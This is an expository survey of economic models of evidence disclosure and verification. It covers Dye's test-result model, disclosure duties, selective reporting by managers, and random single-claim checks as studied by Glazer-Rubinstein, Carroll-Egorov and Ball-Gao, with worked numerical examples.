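The most direct remedy for Dye's problem would be a certificate stating that an applicant has never taken the test. Untested applicants would want one because, at q = 0.9, it would raise their wage from 0.24 to 0.5. Anyone who then showed neither a result nor a certificate must be hiding a result, so the employer could assume the worst about him, and everyone with a result would show it. The employer's error would fall from 0.019 to 0.008. Some error would remain because nobody knows how productive the untested applicants are.

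A certificate helps much less if only some untested applicants can get it. If half of them could prove that they had no result, the cutoff would fall only from 0.24 to 0.19. About nine in ten would need to be able to prove this for the cutoff to fall to 0.09.

Some gaps in the evidence don't stop the receiver from learning the truth. When someone doesn't play the piano, for example, the listener can infer that he can't. Similarly, if only the least productive applicants lacked results, silence would be a bad sign whether or not an applicant was hiding something, so everyone else would show their results. In Dye's model, doubt about whether people have evidence stops unraveling because those without it are average, so people with unfavorable evidence gain by passing for them. Bertomeu's *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale* shows more generally that neither disclosure costs nor missing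 evidence is necessary or sufficient to prevent full revelation.

### Records of which tests were run

The testing company could instead publish a list of everyone who has taken the test. This would have the same effect as every untested applicant having a certificate, but the applicants would not have to do anything. Guttman and colleagues use the same logic in their model of a manager who may have two pieces of information. If investors could tell that he had a second piece, he would have to disclose it, by the usual unraveling argument.

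The list works only if it is complete and records each applicant before he knows his result. Suppose applicants can take a practice version in private and then sign up for the official test only if they did well. An applicant who did badly in private is missing from the list, just like one who never took any test, so the employer again cannot tell the two apart.

A record also doesn't reduce the cost of disclosure. Firms redact information even though readers can see that something is missing. Smith describes a similar case in which US rules require firms to report that they have certain technologies but not how those technologies work. Investors know that the information exists, but some firms still keep the details secret instead of patenting them.

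Aghamolla and Matsuno (2026), in *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure in the dynamic market for lemons*, compare a market where buyers always see a seller's past trades with one where the seller can withhold them. Buyers learn less when the seller can withhold trades, but the outcome may be better overall, because sellers behave differently when they know buyers will see all their trades.

Without a record, the receiver may still become more confident that the adviser has evidence. Jiang notes that a firm becomes more likely to disclose bad news as its earnings announcement approaches, because investors are increasingly sure that it knows the figures. In the test results example, this corresponds to a rise in q.

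Outside news can also prompt people to disclose evidence they had withheld. At q = 0.9, an applicant with a result of 0.2 hides it and earns 0.24. Suppose the employer then unexpectedly learns from a former colleague that his productivity is at most 0.3. The wage for silence falls to 0.07, so he shows his result, and she realizes that he may have had it all along. Jung and Kwon point out that managers can reveal earlier withholding in the same way when they respond to bad news by proving that things are not quite so bad. Acharya and colleagues find that bad market news can prompt firms to disclose at once, while good news delays disclosure.

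### Duties to disclose

A law could require every applicant with a result to show it. If applicants obeyed, silence would mean only that they had no result, and the employer would pay silent applicants 0.5. But this high wage makes hiding a result more tempting, so the outcome depends on how the law punishes it.

Making offenders compensate the people they misled can backfire. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) studies a seller who must pay damages in proportion to the buyer's overpayment if an investigator finds that he withheld information. As long as the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment, the seller still gains by hiding bad news. Raising the damages makes him hide more of it, because buyers will pay more for a product if they might get some of their money back.

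Suppose investigators catch half of the applicants who hide results, and each applicant caught must refund whatever the employer overpaid. At q = 0.9, the wage for silence rises from 0.24 to 0.30, and more applicants hide their results. Hiding stops only when the expected damages exceed the gain. A fixed fine paid to the state works better, because the employer doesn't receive it and has no reason to raise the wage. If hiding a result cost an applicant 0.1 in expected fines, the cutoff below which applicants hide results would fall from 0.24 to 0.15.

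Even a duty that everyone obeys may leave the employer worse informed if it discourages applicants from taking the test. Suppose applicants don't know their own productivity before they take it. At q = 0.9 and with no duty, an untested applicant earns 0.24. If he takes the test, he can show a good result and hide a bad one, and he earns 0.53 on average. With the duty, he earns 0.5 on average whether he takes the test or not, so even a small fee would deter him. A seller under such a duty can likewise escape liability by not acquiring information, as Dye points out in the published version of his paper.

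Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study this tradeoff for firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. A firm that must disclose its findings still gains from learning the risk, because it can adjust its price. But it gains less than it would if it could hide bad findings, so fewer firms investigate. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. If firms must compensate consumers for all harm, the two rules lead to the same outcome, because consumers no longer care how dangerous the product is.

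In other models, the case for a duty to disclose depends on who investigates and what they already know. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that such a duty is desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need the freedom to stay silent in order to seek socially useful information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a duty on sellers no longer gives the ideal outcome when owners know more about their assets than buyers do even before investigating.

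In the example with test results, 90% of applicants have a result when there is no duty, and the employer's error is 0.019. A duty that everyone obeys makes her better informed only if at least 77% of applicants still take the test.

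## What can be learned from a small selection out of a large body of evidence?

A job applicant with one test result can only show it or hide it. Most experts have far more evidence and present only a little of it. A company's managers, for example, may follow dozens of projects and talk about the ones that went well. An investor who sees proof of four successes knows that they are real, but also that the managers chose which projects to show her.

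### Reading the number of successes

In *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, Shin (2003) studied a manager who wants a high share price. His firm has N projects, and each succeeds with probability r. By the time he reports, he has learned each project's outcome with probability q. He can prove any outcome he knows, but he cannot prove that he doesn't know an outcome.

In the simplest equilibrium, he shows every success and hides every failure. If investors expected him to show failures too, they would assume any missing project was unfinished, so he would gain by hiding the failures.

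An investor who understands that the manager reports only the successes he knows about can work out what a missing project is worth. Suppose a project succeeds with probability r, and the manager learns of a success with probability q. The project then succeeds without the manager knowing it with probability r(1 − q), and it is missing from his report with probability 1 − qr. The chance that a missing project succeeded is therefore r(1 − q)/(1 − qr).

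Suppose there are ten projects, each with an even chance of success, and the manager shows four successes:

| Probability q that he knows an outcome | Chance that a missing project succeeded | Expected successes out of ten | Average squared error | Error if he also showed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 6.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
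| 1 | 0% | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

(The errors are averages over all the reports he might make. With no report, the error would be 2.5.)

Before the report, the investor expected five successes in total. A report of four is good news if q is 0.5, because the manager would have 2.5 to show on average, but bad news if q is 0.9, because he would have 4.5. The more a manager knows, the more successes he must show to make the same impression, but the investor also ends up better informed.

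The timing of a report matters too. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a version of the model with several reporting dates. Suppose the manager has an even chance of learning a project's outcome before each report. If he doesn't mention the project, the investor's estimate of its chance of success falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after the first report and to 1/5 after the second. A success shown in the third report then raises her estimate by 80 percentage points, compared with 50 in the first. If he had to show everything he knew, she would learn nothing from his silence and the timing would not matter.

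### When the adviser's knowledge is uncertain

The investor has to know q to use the formula. Shin (2006), in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, considers investors who don't know q. Each success raises their estimate directly, but it also lowers it by suggesting that the manager knows a lot, in which case the missing projects probably failed. Shin suggests that managers might respond by holding back some of their successes.

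This can happen in the example with ten projects. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the investor believes that the manager shows every success he knows of. If he shows one, she expects 5.05 successes in total. If he shows two, she expects only 4.24, because the second success makes it more likely that he knows most of the outcomes and that the projects he left out failed. A manager with two successes would therefore hide one, so she can't be right to believe that he shows them all.

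### One exhibit from an agreed list

The receiver's time may also limit how much evidence he can examine. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study an informed party who can disclose only some of his information. In their model, a seller's product has N attributes, each good or bad, and its value to the buyer is the number of good ones. The seller knows them all but has time to prove only one.

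Suppose there are four attributes, each equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer initially expects two good ones, with an average squared error of 1. In one equilibrium, the seller picks a good attribute at random, if there is one, and shows it. A naive buyer would count that attribute, expect half of the other three to be good, and estimate 2.5. But 15 out of 16 sellers have at least one good attribute to show, so the buyer learns only that this seller is one of them. The correct estimate is 2.13, and the buyer's average squared error across all sellers falls to 0.73.

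Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a second equilibrium, in which the attributes have a known order and the buyer expects to see the first good one:

| Attribute shown | Share of sellers | What the buyer infers about the others | Expected number of good attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | nothing | 2.5 |
| Second | 1/4 | the first is bad | 2.0 |
| Third | 1/8 | the first two are bad | 1.5 |
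| Fourth | 1/16 | the first three are bad | 1.0 |
| No good attribute | 1/16 | all four are bad | 0 |

The buyer's error is now 0.53. The seller will follow the order without being forced to, because showing a later attribute would only lower the buyer's estimate.

The order helps because the buyer learns from the position of the exhibit as well as from the exhibit itself. If the seller shows the third attribute, she can infer that he had nothing good to show in the first two places. On average she learns the state of 1.9 attributes from one exhibit. In general, if each of N attributes is good with probability r, she learns the state of [1 − (1 − r)^N]/r of them. On a long list this is about two when r is 1/2, so one exhibit from a list of a hundred leaves about 98 unknown. It is about ten when r is 1/10, so the order is most useful when good attributes are rare.

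The two sides also have to agree on the order before the seller can tailor it to what he knows. If he could number the attributes after inspecting them, he would put a good one first. Every seller with at least one good attribute would then show a good "first" attribute, and the buyer's estimate would fall back to 2.13.

Without an agreed order, restricting what the seller may choose from can help. Fishman and Hagerty show that rules limiting discretion can make disclosures more informative. In the example, if the seller may show only the first or second attribute, and picks at random when both are good, the buyer's error falls from 0.73 to 0.67, because a good attribute is stronger evidence when the seller had only two to choose from. But if he must show the first attribute whether it is good or bad, the error rises to 0.75. Some discretion helps the buyer because the seller's choice also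 conveys information.

### How large the pool is

Suppose a treatment works either for half of all patients or for one in ten. Its seller shows five patients for whom it worked, as he would whenever he had at least five such patients. If he treated ten patients, he would have at least five successes 62% of the time with the good treatment and 0.16% of the time with the poor one. Seeing the five cases then multiplies the odds that the treatment is good by about 380.

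The same five cases multiply the odds by 23 if he treated 20 patients, by 1.8 if he treated 50, and by 1.02 if he treated 100. A buyer who has no idea how many patients he treated can't tell whether the cases are nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, even after checking each one. An independent count of his patients would help her a great deal, even if she learned nothing about how the others fared.

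In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Shaofei Jiang (2019) considers a body of evidence with no upper limit on its size. New hedge funds often trade with internal capital before they admit outside investors. The manager can later show investors part of his trading record, leaving out the earliest weeks but not weeks from the middle. Because investors don't know when he began trading, even a long record may omit earlier, worse weeks.

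In one equilibrium, the manager shows nothing and investors rely on their prior beliefs. If he showed a record, they would assume that many bad weeks came before it. Investors can dismiss any record this way because it could always be part of a longer one, whereas an employer can't do the same with an applicant's exact test result.

Jiang excludes this outcome by assuming that investors take an unexpected record at face value, and that a manager shows his whole record unless he can do better by cutting it. In the model, only the surplus of a complete record matters, meaning the number of weeks with high returns minus the number with low returns. Suppose a fund's returns, from oldest to newest, were low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks and the last four weeks both have a surplus of two. The manager shows at least the last four weeks, because a younger fund could match two good weeks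 but might not have a four-week record.

Some managers show even more, including early losses that they could have left out. If every manager with a poor record hid it, investors would think so badly of hidden records that a manager whose record was only slightly poor would do better to show it. Showing the early losses does not reduce what investors are willing to put in, because they would already have suspected that a shorter record left out similar losses.

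### Choosing projects that produce good evidence

Advisers can also influence what evidence comes into existence. In *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018), a manager secretly chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. With probability q, he gets proof of the outcome in time to show it to investors. If q is at most 1/2, he always chooses the risky project. Investors expect this, so the share price averages 3 instead of 4. He would be better off if he could commit to the safe project, or if he had no control over what investors learned.

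When q is above 1/2, investors are more suspicious of silence. If they expected the risky project, they would pay less than 2 for a silent firm, and the manager would prefer the safe project because he could probably prove that it was worth 4. But if they expected the safe project, he would prefer the risky one. In equilibrium he chooses each project some of the time, and the firm is worth 2 + 2q on average, or 3.8 when q is 0.9.

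The loss can be larger with other sets of projects. If no project can be worth less than zero, the firm's average value is at least 1/(2 − q) of the best attainable. This fraction is 91% at q = 0.9 and approaches one half as q approaches zero.

When the manager settles on a single project, the loss cannot exceed half of the best project's average value. Let F be the average value of the project he chooses, G that of the best project, and s the price of a silent firm. When he has proof, he gets the outcome or s, whichever is larger. This averages at most F + s with his chosen project and at least G with the best one. Since he preferred his own choice, F + s is at least G. Investors never pay more than F for a silent firm, so s is at most F, and F must be at least half of G.

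The limit is less severe if the manager also cares about the firm's eventual value. If he gives that value a quarter of the weight in his decisions, the firm keeps at least 75% of the best attainable value. But if projects can lose any amount of money, the firm can too.

A rival who can also show the outcome would publicize the manager's failures and hide his successes, so a manager who faces a better-informed rival becomes too cautious. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the manager chooses the best project when he and the rival are equally likely to have proof. They also show that a manager without a rival favors projects that are more likely to produce evidence, even when they are worth less.

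### Choosing the test

An adviser who cannot change the facts may still choose how to test them. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that sellers choose the test that minimizes the price buyers will pay when a seller shows no results, even though no seller wants that price to be low. Suppose buyers expect a test under which a silent seller's product is worth 0.30 on average, and under another test it would be worth 0.24. A seller who secretly took the second test would have better results to show, and buyers would still pay him 0.30 if he showed nothing. All the sellers would therefore switch to the second test.

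Many different tests can lead an employer to value silent applicants equally low. In the earlier example, where 90% of applicants had an exact test result, she valued a silent applicant at 0.24. She would do the same if they took a pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.24, so applicants have no reason to pay more for the exact test. The employer would much prefer the exact test, because her average squared error is 0.019 with it and 0.052 with the pass/fail test.

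DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose their own tests, and that a regulator could make these tests more informative by raising the standard. In the example, a pass mark of 0.5 would reduce the employer's error to 0.032. The employer can't get this result just by expecting applicants to take the harder test, because an applicant who took an easier one would then earn 0.52 on average instead of 0.50. Someone has to withdraw the easier tests. A certifier with a monopoly would set a higher standard to increase its revenue, but it would also test fewer sellers.

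### Choosing what to find out

In Escudé (2026), *Covert learning and disclosure*, the adviser decides in secret how much to learn. Suppose a consultant investigates whether a new factory will be profitable, and he and his client both initially put the chance at 25%. The client will invest a modest sum if she thinks the chance is at least 40%, and a large sum if at least 80%. The consultant earns 1 from a modest investment, 3 from a large one, and nothing otherwise. Research costs him nothing, and he can make his study as strict or as lenient as he likes.

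If the client could see how the expert designed the study, the expert would design it so that every profitable factory and one in twelve unprofitable ones passed. A factory that passed would then have an 80% chance of being profitable, just enough for the client to make a large investment.

Suppose she can't see the design, and he can prove only that the chance is at least 50%. If she took this proof to mean 80%, he would secretly make the study more lenient, so that it approved more factories, until approval meant exactly 50%. He would stop there because below 50% he could no longer produce the proof. She therefore correctly assumes 50%. She learns everything he found out, but this isn't much, because he deliberately chose a study that would tell him little.

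How much he learns depends on what he can prove:

| What he can prove | Chance of profit after approval | His average pay | Client's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no useful study | 0 | 0.188 |
| "at least 50%" | 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| "at least 50%" and "at least 90%" | 90% | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| the exact chance | 80% | 0.94 | 0.050 |
| only that profit is certain | 100% | 0.75 | 0 |

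The consultant earns the most when he can prove exactly what he found, but the client is better informed when he can prove only what he knows for certain. He then has to find out the truth to earn anything, and she learns it too. If he could get credit for showing an 80% chance, he would have no reason to learn more.

This advantage depends on certainty being attainable. If even the best study could establish only a 95% chance of profit, a consultant whose client demanded certainty could never meet that standard and would have no reason to investigate.

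## How much can a receiver learn by checking one claim out of many?

In the examples so far, the adviser decided which evidence to show. Suppose instead that he can only talk, but the receiver can check one of his claims. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a receiver in this position. Their examples include an employer who has time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers, and a judge who can investigate only one of two witnesses.

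### One test and a decision to hire

A programmer applies for a job. His math skill x and his coding skill y are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only he knows them. The employer wants to hire him if x + y is at least 1, but he wants the job in any case.

If the employer can't test a candidate, she learns nothing from his claims. She can then only hire everyone or nobody, and either way she is wrong half the time.

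If she always tests math, her best rule is to hire applicants who score at least 1/2. She then hires some whose coding is too weak and turns away others whose coding would have made up for their math. Each mistake happens an eighth of the time, so she is wrong a quarter of the time.

She can do better by asking the applicant which skill to test. He will name his higher one, so she has to raise the pass mark. With a pass mark z of at least 1/2, her probability of a mistake is

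(1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2,

where (1 − z)² is the share of applicants who pass although their total is below 1, and (2z − 1)²/2 is the share who would fail either test although their total is at least 1. The sum is smallest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/6. If she left the pass mark at 1/2, she would still be wrong a quarter of the time, and asking him would have gained her nothing.

She doesn't have to commit to the new pass mark. When an applicant names his better skill and scores v, his other skill could be anything from 0 to v, and his total is at least 1 with probability 2 − 1/v. That probability exceeds one half exactly when v is above 2/3.

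Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule gets the error below 1/6. Consider an applicant with 0.6 in both math and coding, whom the employer should hire. Two others each match him in one skill but have only 0.27 in the other, so she should reject both. If she hires the good applicant after testing one skill, the applicant who matches him in that skill could make the same claims, pass the same test and be wrongly hired. If she rejects the good applicant, she also makes a mistake. Her error probabilities for the three applicants therefore add up to at least 1 under any rule. Half of all applicants can be grouped into separate trios like this, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all applicants.

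Choosing the test at random doesn't help her in this example, but it does in others. Suppose there are three skills, an applicant is equally likely to have any of the eight possible combinations, and she wants someone with at least two. If his message always determines which skill she tests, she is wrong at least 25% of the time. Suppose instead that he names two skills and she tosses a coin to decide which to test. Then only applicants with exactly one skill can fool her, and they succeed half the time, so her error rate falls to 18.75%.

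Checking at random can help the judge even more. Suppose each of two witnesses gives one of ten equally likely accounts, and the judge should release the suspect if the accounts differ. She can't learn anything about whether they differ from one account alone. If she released everyone, she would be wrong 10% of the time, and no rule without randomness can get this below 9%. But if the suspect's lawyer has to state both accounts and she checks one at random, she is wrong only 5% of the time.

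With two qualities, the receiver can always keep her error rate at or below 1/3. Let δ be the share of advisers whose requests she should grant. If she refuses everyone, her error rate is δ. If she asks for both claims and checks one at random, her error rate is at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is never above 1/3.

### Why a random request makes unseen evidence count

The pianist in the earlier example could play both classical music and blues, but she could not prove it when there was time for only one piece. She can prove it if she first claims to play both styles and the listener then tosses a coin to choose which one she plays.

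Ben-Porath and colleagues give a version with money. Anyone who claims to have both pieces of evidence is asked for one at random. She gets $1 if she can produce it and pays a $10 fine if she can't. Someone with only one would lose $4.50 on average by claiming both, so only those who have both make the claim. Similarly, the listener hears the pianist play only one piece but also learns about the other, because the pianist was willing to let the coin choose between them.

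Without the fine, a person with one piece of evidence would win the dollar half the time, so everyone with one piece would try. Glazer and Rubinstein's employer has this problem because she cannot fine anyone, and an applicant who would get nothing by being honest loses nothing by lying. An adviser whose honest report would earn him something could lose that reward by lying.

### One test that reveals both skills

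Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, study advisers of this kind. Suppose the employer hires every programmer and pays a wage equal to her estimate of x + y. She can still give only one test. What she learns depends on how they choose it:

| How they choose the test | Her average squared error about x + y |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.167 |
| She always tests math | 0.083 |
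| He picks the test | 0.042 |
| He names the odds of each test | 0 |

In the last row, the applicant tells her with what probability p she should test his math, and she tests his coding otherwise. An honest applicant names

p = x/(x + y).

Suppose his math skill is 0.6 and his coding skill is 0.2, so he names 75%. Those odds are three to one, so she knows that his math is three times as good as his coding. If she tests math, she finds 0.6 and infers that his coding is 0.2. If she tests coding, she finds 0.2 and infers that his math is 0.6. Either way she learns both skills and pays him 0.8.

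He might say 60% to make his coding look better. Then 60% of the time she tests math, finds 0.6, infers that his coding is 0.4, and pays 1.0. The other 40% of the time she tests coding, finds 0.2, infers that his math is 0.3, and pays 0.5. His average wage is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as he would have earned by telling the truth.

The same thing happens with any other odds. She pays x/p if she tests math and y/(1 − p) if she tests coding, so his average wage is

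p × x/p + (1 − p) × y/(1 − p) = x + y,

and p drops out. More extreme lies can also give him away. If he said 30%, a math score of 0.6 would imply a coding skill of 1.4, which is impossible.

This removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to be honest. If he is risk-averse, he prefers honesty, because it earns him 0.8 for certain, while the lie earns him either 1.0 or 0.5. Carroll and Egorov prove that any scheme that achieves *full learning*, in which the receiver ends up knowing the adviser's type exactly, still works if the adviser is risk-averse. But an applicant who enjoys risk may prefer to lie. If his satisfaction were the square of his wage, the lie would be worth 0.70 on average and the truth 0.64.

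### A hundred claims and one check

The method works for any number of claims as long as their values add up. Suppose the adviser's qualities are a₁, …, aₙ, and a reputation for having them is worth v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ) to him. He states all of them, and the receiver checks claim i with probability

vᵢ(aᵢ) / [v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ)],

which is its share of the total. If the check contradicts him, she treats him as the worst type.

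For example, suppose a client sends an insurer a list of 100 stolen items worth $50,000 in total, and the insurer can investigate only one. The insurer picks an item with probability proportional to its listed value, so it investigates an item listed at $5,000 with probability 10%. If the item it investigates turns out to be false, it refuses the whole claim. A client who really lost $45,000 and adds an invented item worth $5,000 collects $50,000 with probability 90% and nothing otherwise. He gets $45,000 on average, the same amount he would get by leaving out the invented item.

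Carroll and Egorov show that these are the only probabilities that work. If the insurer investigated the $5,000 item less than 10% of the time, inventing it would be profitable. Every other item must also be investigated with a probability at least equal to its share of the total. These shares add up to exactly one check, so no item can be investigated more often than its share.

When the adviser chose which one of a hundred attributes to show, about 98 of them remained unknown. Here the receiver also sees only one attribute, but she learns all hundred because she picks it at random after the adviser has committed to a claim about each one, and a lie about any of them puts the value of the others at risk.

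### When claims depend on each other

Often the value of one claim depends on the others. Write V(a) for what the adviser earns when the receiver believes his qualities are a. For any group S of claims, write V(a|S) for what he would earn if she believed the claims in S and thought his other qualities were zero. Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is possible exactly when

V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S V(a|S)

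for every type a and every set of nonnegative weights λ_S such that, for each claim, the weights of the groups containing it add up to 1.

The proof uses an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. It must be possible to divide V(a) among the claims so that the combined share of any group S is at most V(a|S), what the group would be worth on its own. The receiver then checks each claim with probability equal to its share divided by V(a). An adviser who claims every quality but has only those in S earns on average the combined share of S, which is no more than he could earn by being honest.

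With two qualities, the condition is V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y). It holds whenever the qualities are *substitutes*, which means that an improvement in one is worth less when the other is high. Suppose a company has two independent backup systems that work with probabilities x and y, and its engineer's bonus equals the chance that at least one works, x + y − xy. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.5, the bonus is 0.8, less than the 1.1 in total that the two systems would earn separately. The company can then test the first system with any probability from 37.5% to 75%. If the bonus depended only on the better system, the company could always test the one that the engineer said was better.

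Full learning is impossible when the qualities are strict *complements*, meaning that an improvement in one is worth more when the other is high. Suppose the machine needs both systems, so the bonus is xy. An engineer whose second system is useless earns nothing by admitting it, so he will claim that both work unless the company is certain to check the second system. The same is true of the first system, and the company can't check both. Full learning is also impossible if the bonus depends on the worse of the two systems.

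Even slight complementarity, as in the bonus x + y + 0.1xy, rules out full learning, but the receiver may still learn a lot. In an earlier version of their paper, Carroll and Egorov found a way to distinguish an arbitrarily large set of types when the payoffs are close to those for substitutes. They leave open the most she can learn when full learning is impossible.

How much a receiver can learn from one check depends on how the adviser's reward varies with his qualities. In both hiring examples, the employer cares about x + y, the sum of the applicant's two skills. If she pays a wage equal to x + y, she can learn everything from one test. But if she can only hire or reject, an applicant with 0.6 in both skills gets the job, while he would get nothing with either skill alone. The skills are then complements, and she still makes the wrong decision a sixth of the time with one test.

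The steps of an argument are an extreme case of complements if one false step makes the whole argument fail. Suppose an adviser presents an argument with 100 steps, and the receiver will act on it only if she believes every one. If one step is false and she checks a single step at random, she misses the flaw 99% of the time. An adviser who would gain nothing by admitting the flaw will therefore present the argument anyway. If the receiver initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step, finding that the step she checked is true raises her confidence in the argument from 50% to only 50.25%.

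The insurer also faced 100 claims and made one check, but a false item on the list added only its own value. Here, one false step can win the adviser everything he hopes to gain. To deter him, the penalty for being caught would have to be 99 times that gain, unless he could rewrite the argument so that a single error appeared in many places. An adviser with several independent reasons for the same conclusion is much easier to check, at least if each reason adds some support by itself.

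### What the receiver has to know

The checking probabilities don't depend on how common each type is, so the receiver doesn't need to know this. But with a single random check, she must know how much the adviser values a good impression on each quality compared with the others. The homeowner, by contrast, could ignore the size of the roofer's bias when he could prove the damage.

Suppose an interviewer thinks the programmer's wage will be x + y, but the programmer knows the company has decided to pay 2x + y. If his skills are x = 0.6 in math and y = 0.2, he would earn 1.4 by honestly naming 75% for math. If he names 83%, he earns 1.47 on average, and the interviewer gets both the total and the balance of his skills wrong. If she had known the formula, she could have asked him to name odds of 2x/(2x + y) for math, and he would have had no reason to lie.

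The adviser's payoff may also depend on what he is really like. For example, an applicant who exaggerates his skill may have to work harder once hired to keep up the impression. Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is still possible if he gains more from exaggerating than he loses from the extra effort. If the extra effort outweighs the gain, highly skilled applicants would rather pretend to be less skilled so they can work less.

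**Inexact checks.** The insurer's method fails if its investigators make small errors, because nearly every honest claim would look false. Small errors do less harm when the adviser names the odds. If the employer tests coding and finds 0.25 instead of 0.2, she estimates the programmer's total as 1.0 instead of 0.8. The same error in a math test would raise her estimate only to 0.87. Carroll and Egorov give an example in which the receiver learns the adviser's type almost perfectly when the errors are small.

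Checking only one item still gives the receiver a less accurate estimate than checking them all. Suppose a list has 100 items of equal value, and an investigator is typically off by 10% on each. An insurer that estimates the total from one item will typically be off by 10%. If it investigated all 100 and the errors were independent, it would be off by about 1%. Ball and Kattwinkel (2019) go further and study tests that the adviser passes with a probability that depends on his type.

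**Advisers who don't know their own type.** An honest client who misremembers the value of a stolen watch could lose his entire claim. Again, naming the odds is safer. A programmer who overrates both skills by 20% still names the right odds, and the employer still learns the truth. If he overrates only his coding, as 0.3 instead of 0.2, he names 67%, and she will estimate his total as either 0.9 or 0.6. Carroll and Egorov note that a professor could in principle ask students how good they are at each topic and then set one random question. They suggest setting several questions, because students may not know how good they are and one question may be too noisy.

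**Harsh beliefs after a lie.** When the insurer catches a lie, it pays nothing, even if it has just confirmed that the client lost something. An employer may not be able to treat a liar this harshly. If a programmer claims a coding score of 0.9 and the employer finds 0.5, she knows that he is worth more than nothing. Carroll and Egorov therefore also consider *trusted verification*, where the receiver must believe what the check shows, even after a lie.

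Full learning is still possible for all substitutes, though the receiver may have to choose her checks differently. Suppose the adviser's payoff is the higher of his two qualities. Both are 1, but he claims that they are 1 and 2. If she checks each claim with probability one half, he gets 2 when she checks the true claim and 1 when she finds the lie. His average payoff is 1.5, which is more than the 1 he would get by telling the truth. If she always checks the higher claim, he gets 1 and gains nothing by lying.

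For some other payoffs, full learning requires harsh treatment of those caught lying. Suppose a programmer has two skills, x and y, each between 0 and 1. He gets a base salary of 1 if he has any skill, plus a bonus of xy. If the employer can withhold the salary when she catches him lying, she can learn both skills by testing each half the time. If she has to pay the salary anyway, full learning is impossible, because he no longer risks losing it by lying to get a bigger bonus.

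With smooth payoffs and substitutes, the adviser can state the odds, and the receiver never needs harsh beliefs. Any result of the check could have come from some honest adviser who stated those odds, so the receiver can believe it.

### Talk that guides the check

Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, consider a buyer who makes no commitment and can only accept or reject a product at a fixed price. The product has N attributes, each good or bad. The seller, who always wants a sale, says something about the attributes. The buyer checks one attribute and then decides whether to buy.

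Talk alone would not affect the receiver's decision, but here it can influence what she checks, which changes what she can infer from a good result.

In the equilibria that Ball and Gao study, the seller names his k best attributes without saying how good they are or which of them is best. The buyer checks one of the k at random and buys if it is good. In one of their examples, a product has four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each is worth 1 to the buyer. At a price of 1.5, the outcomes are:

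| What the seller names | Probability of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.75 |
| His best attribute | 80% | 0.80 |
| His best two | 70% | 0.85 |
| His best three | 60% | 0.83 |

Talk helps the seller sell more because the buyer looks where his product is strongest. It also helps the buyer because she is less likely to reject a decent product after happening to check its one bad attribute. If she knew everything, she would gain 0.90.

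The price limits what the seller can achieve. If he names only his best attribute, a good result proves only that he has at least one good attribute. At a price above 1.67, the buyer would rather check an attribute he didn't name, since a good result there would be much stronger evidence. She is willing to check a named attribute at prices up to 2 if he names his best two, and up to 2.33 if he names his best three.

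Ball and Gao prove that the seller benefits from talking to the buyer exactly when the price is between two limits, here 1 and 2.33. At or below 1, she would buy even after a bad result, so he doesn't need to steer her. Above 2.33, she would like to know which attributes are worst so that she could check one of them, but he can't be trusted to tell her, because if she believed him, he would call his best attributes his worst.

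A seller who could also set the price in this example would charge 3 and say nothing useful. The buyer would check an attribute at random, buy half the time, and gain nothing on average. With other products, the seller does better at a price where the seller's claims help the buyer decide. With two attributes, for instance, such a price is optimal when products with one good attribute are at least twice as common as products with two.

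Ball and Gao also find that, in every equilibrium, a product with j − 1 good attributes sells at least (j − 1)/j times as often as a product with j. The worse product's seller can say whatever the better product's seller would say, and the buyer notices only if she checks the one attribute on which the products differ.

The same limit applies to the argument with 100 steps. If the receiver can check only one step and the worst she can do is reject the argument, she will necessarily accept an argument with one false step at least 99% as often as a sound one. This reasoning depends only on what the adviser would do, so commitment doesn't help her. If she could check ten steps, the minimum would still be 90%.

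### When the receiver sets the reward

All these receivers take the adviser's interests as given. In *Computational principal-agent problems*, Azar and Micali let the receiver design the adviser's pay. She wants to know the value of a calculation on many numbers, such as the results of 100 experiments, and the adviser can find the numbers more cheaply than she can. His only interest in the answer is what she pays him for it.

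If the receiver wants the sum of the expert's results, one check is enough, and the expert doesn't have to report the individual numbers. The receiver divides the reported total by the number of experiments, repeats one experiment chosen at random, and pays the expert less the larger the squared gap between that average and the new result. With a squared penalty, the best guess about a randomly drawn number is the average, so the expert does best by reporting the true total.

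Suppose the results are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the average is 0.5. His expected penalty is 0.087 if he reports the truth and 0.097 if his total implies an average of 0.6. The difference is small, and with 100 experiments, getting one wrong would barely change his expected pay. If the experiments are expensive, she has to scale up the whole reward until he gains by running them all. An adviser with his own stake in the answer would need a reward large enough to outweigh that stake too.

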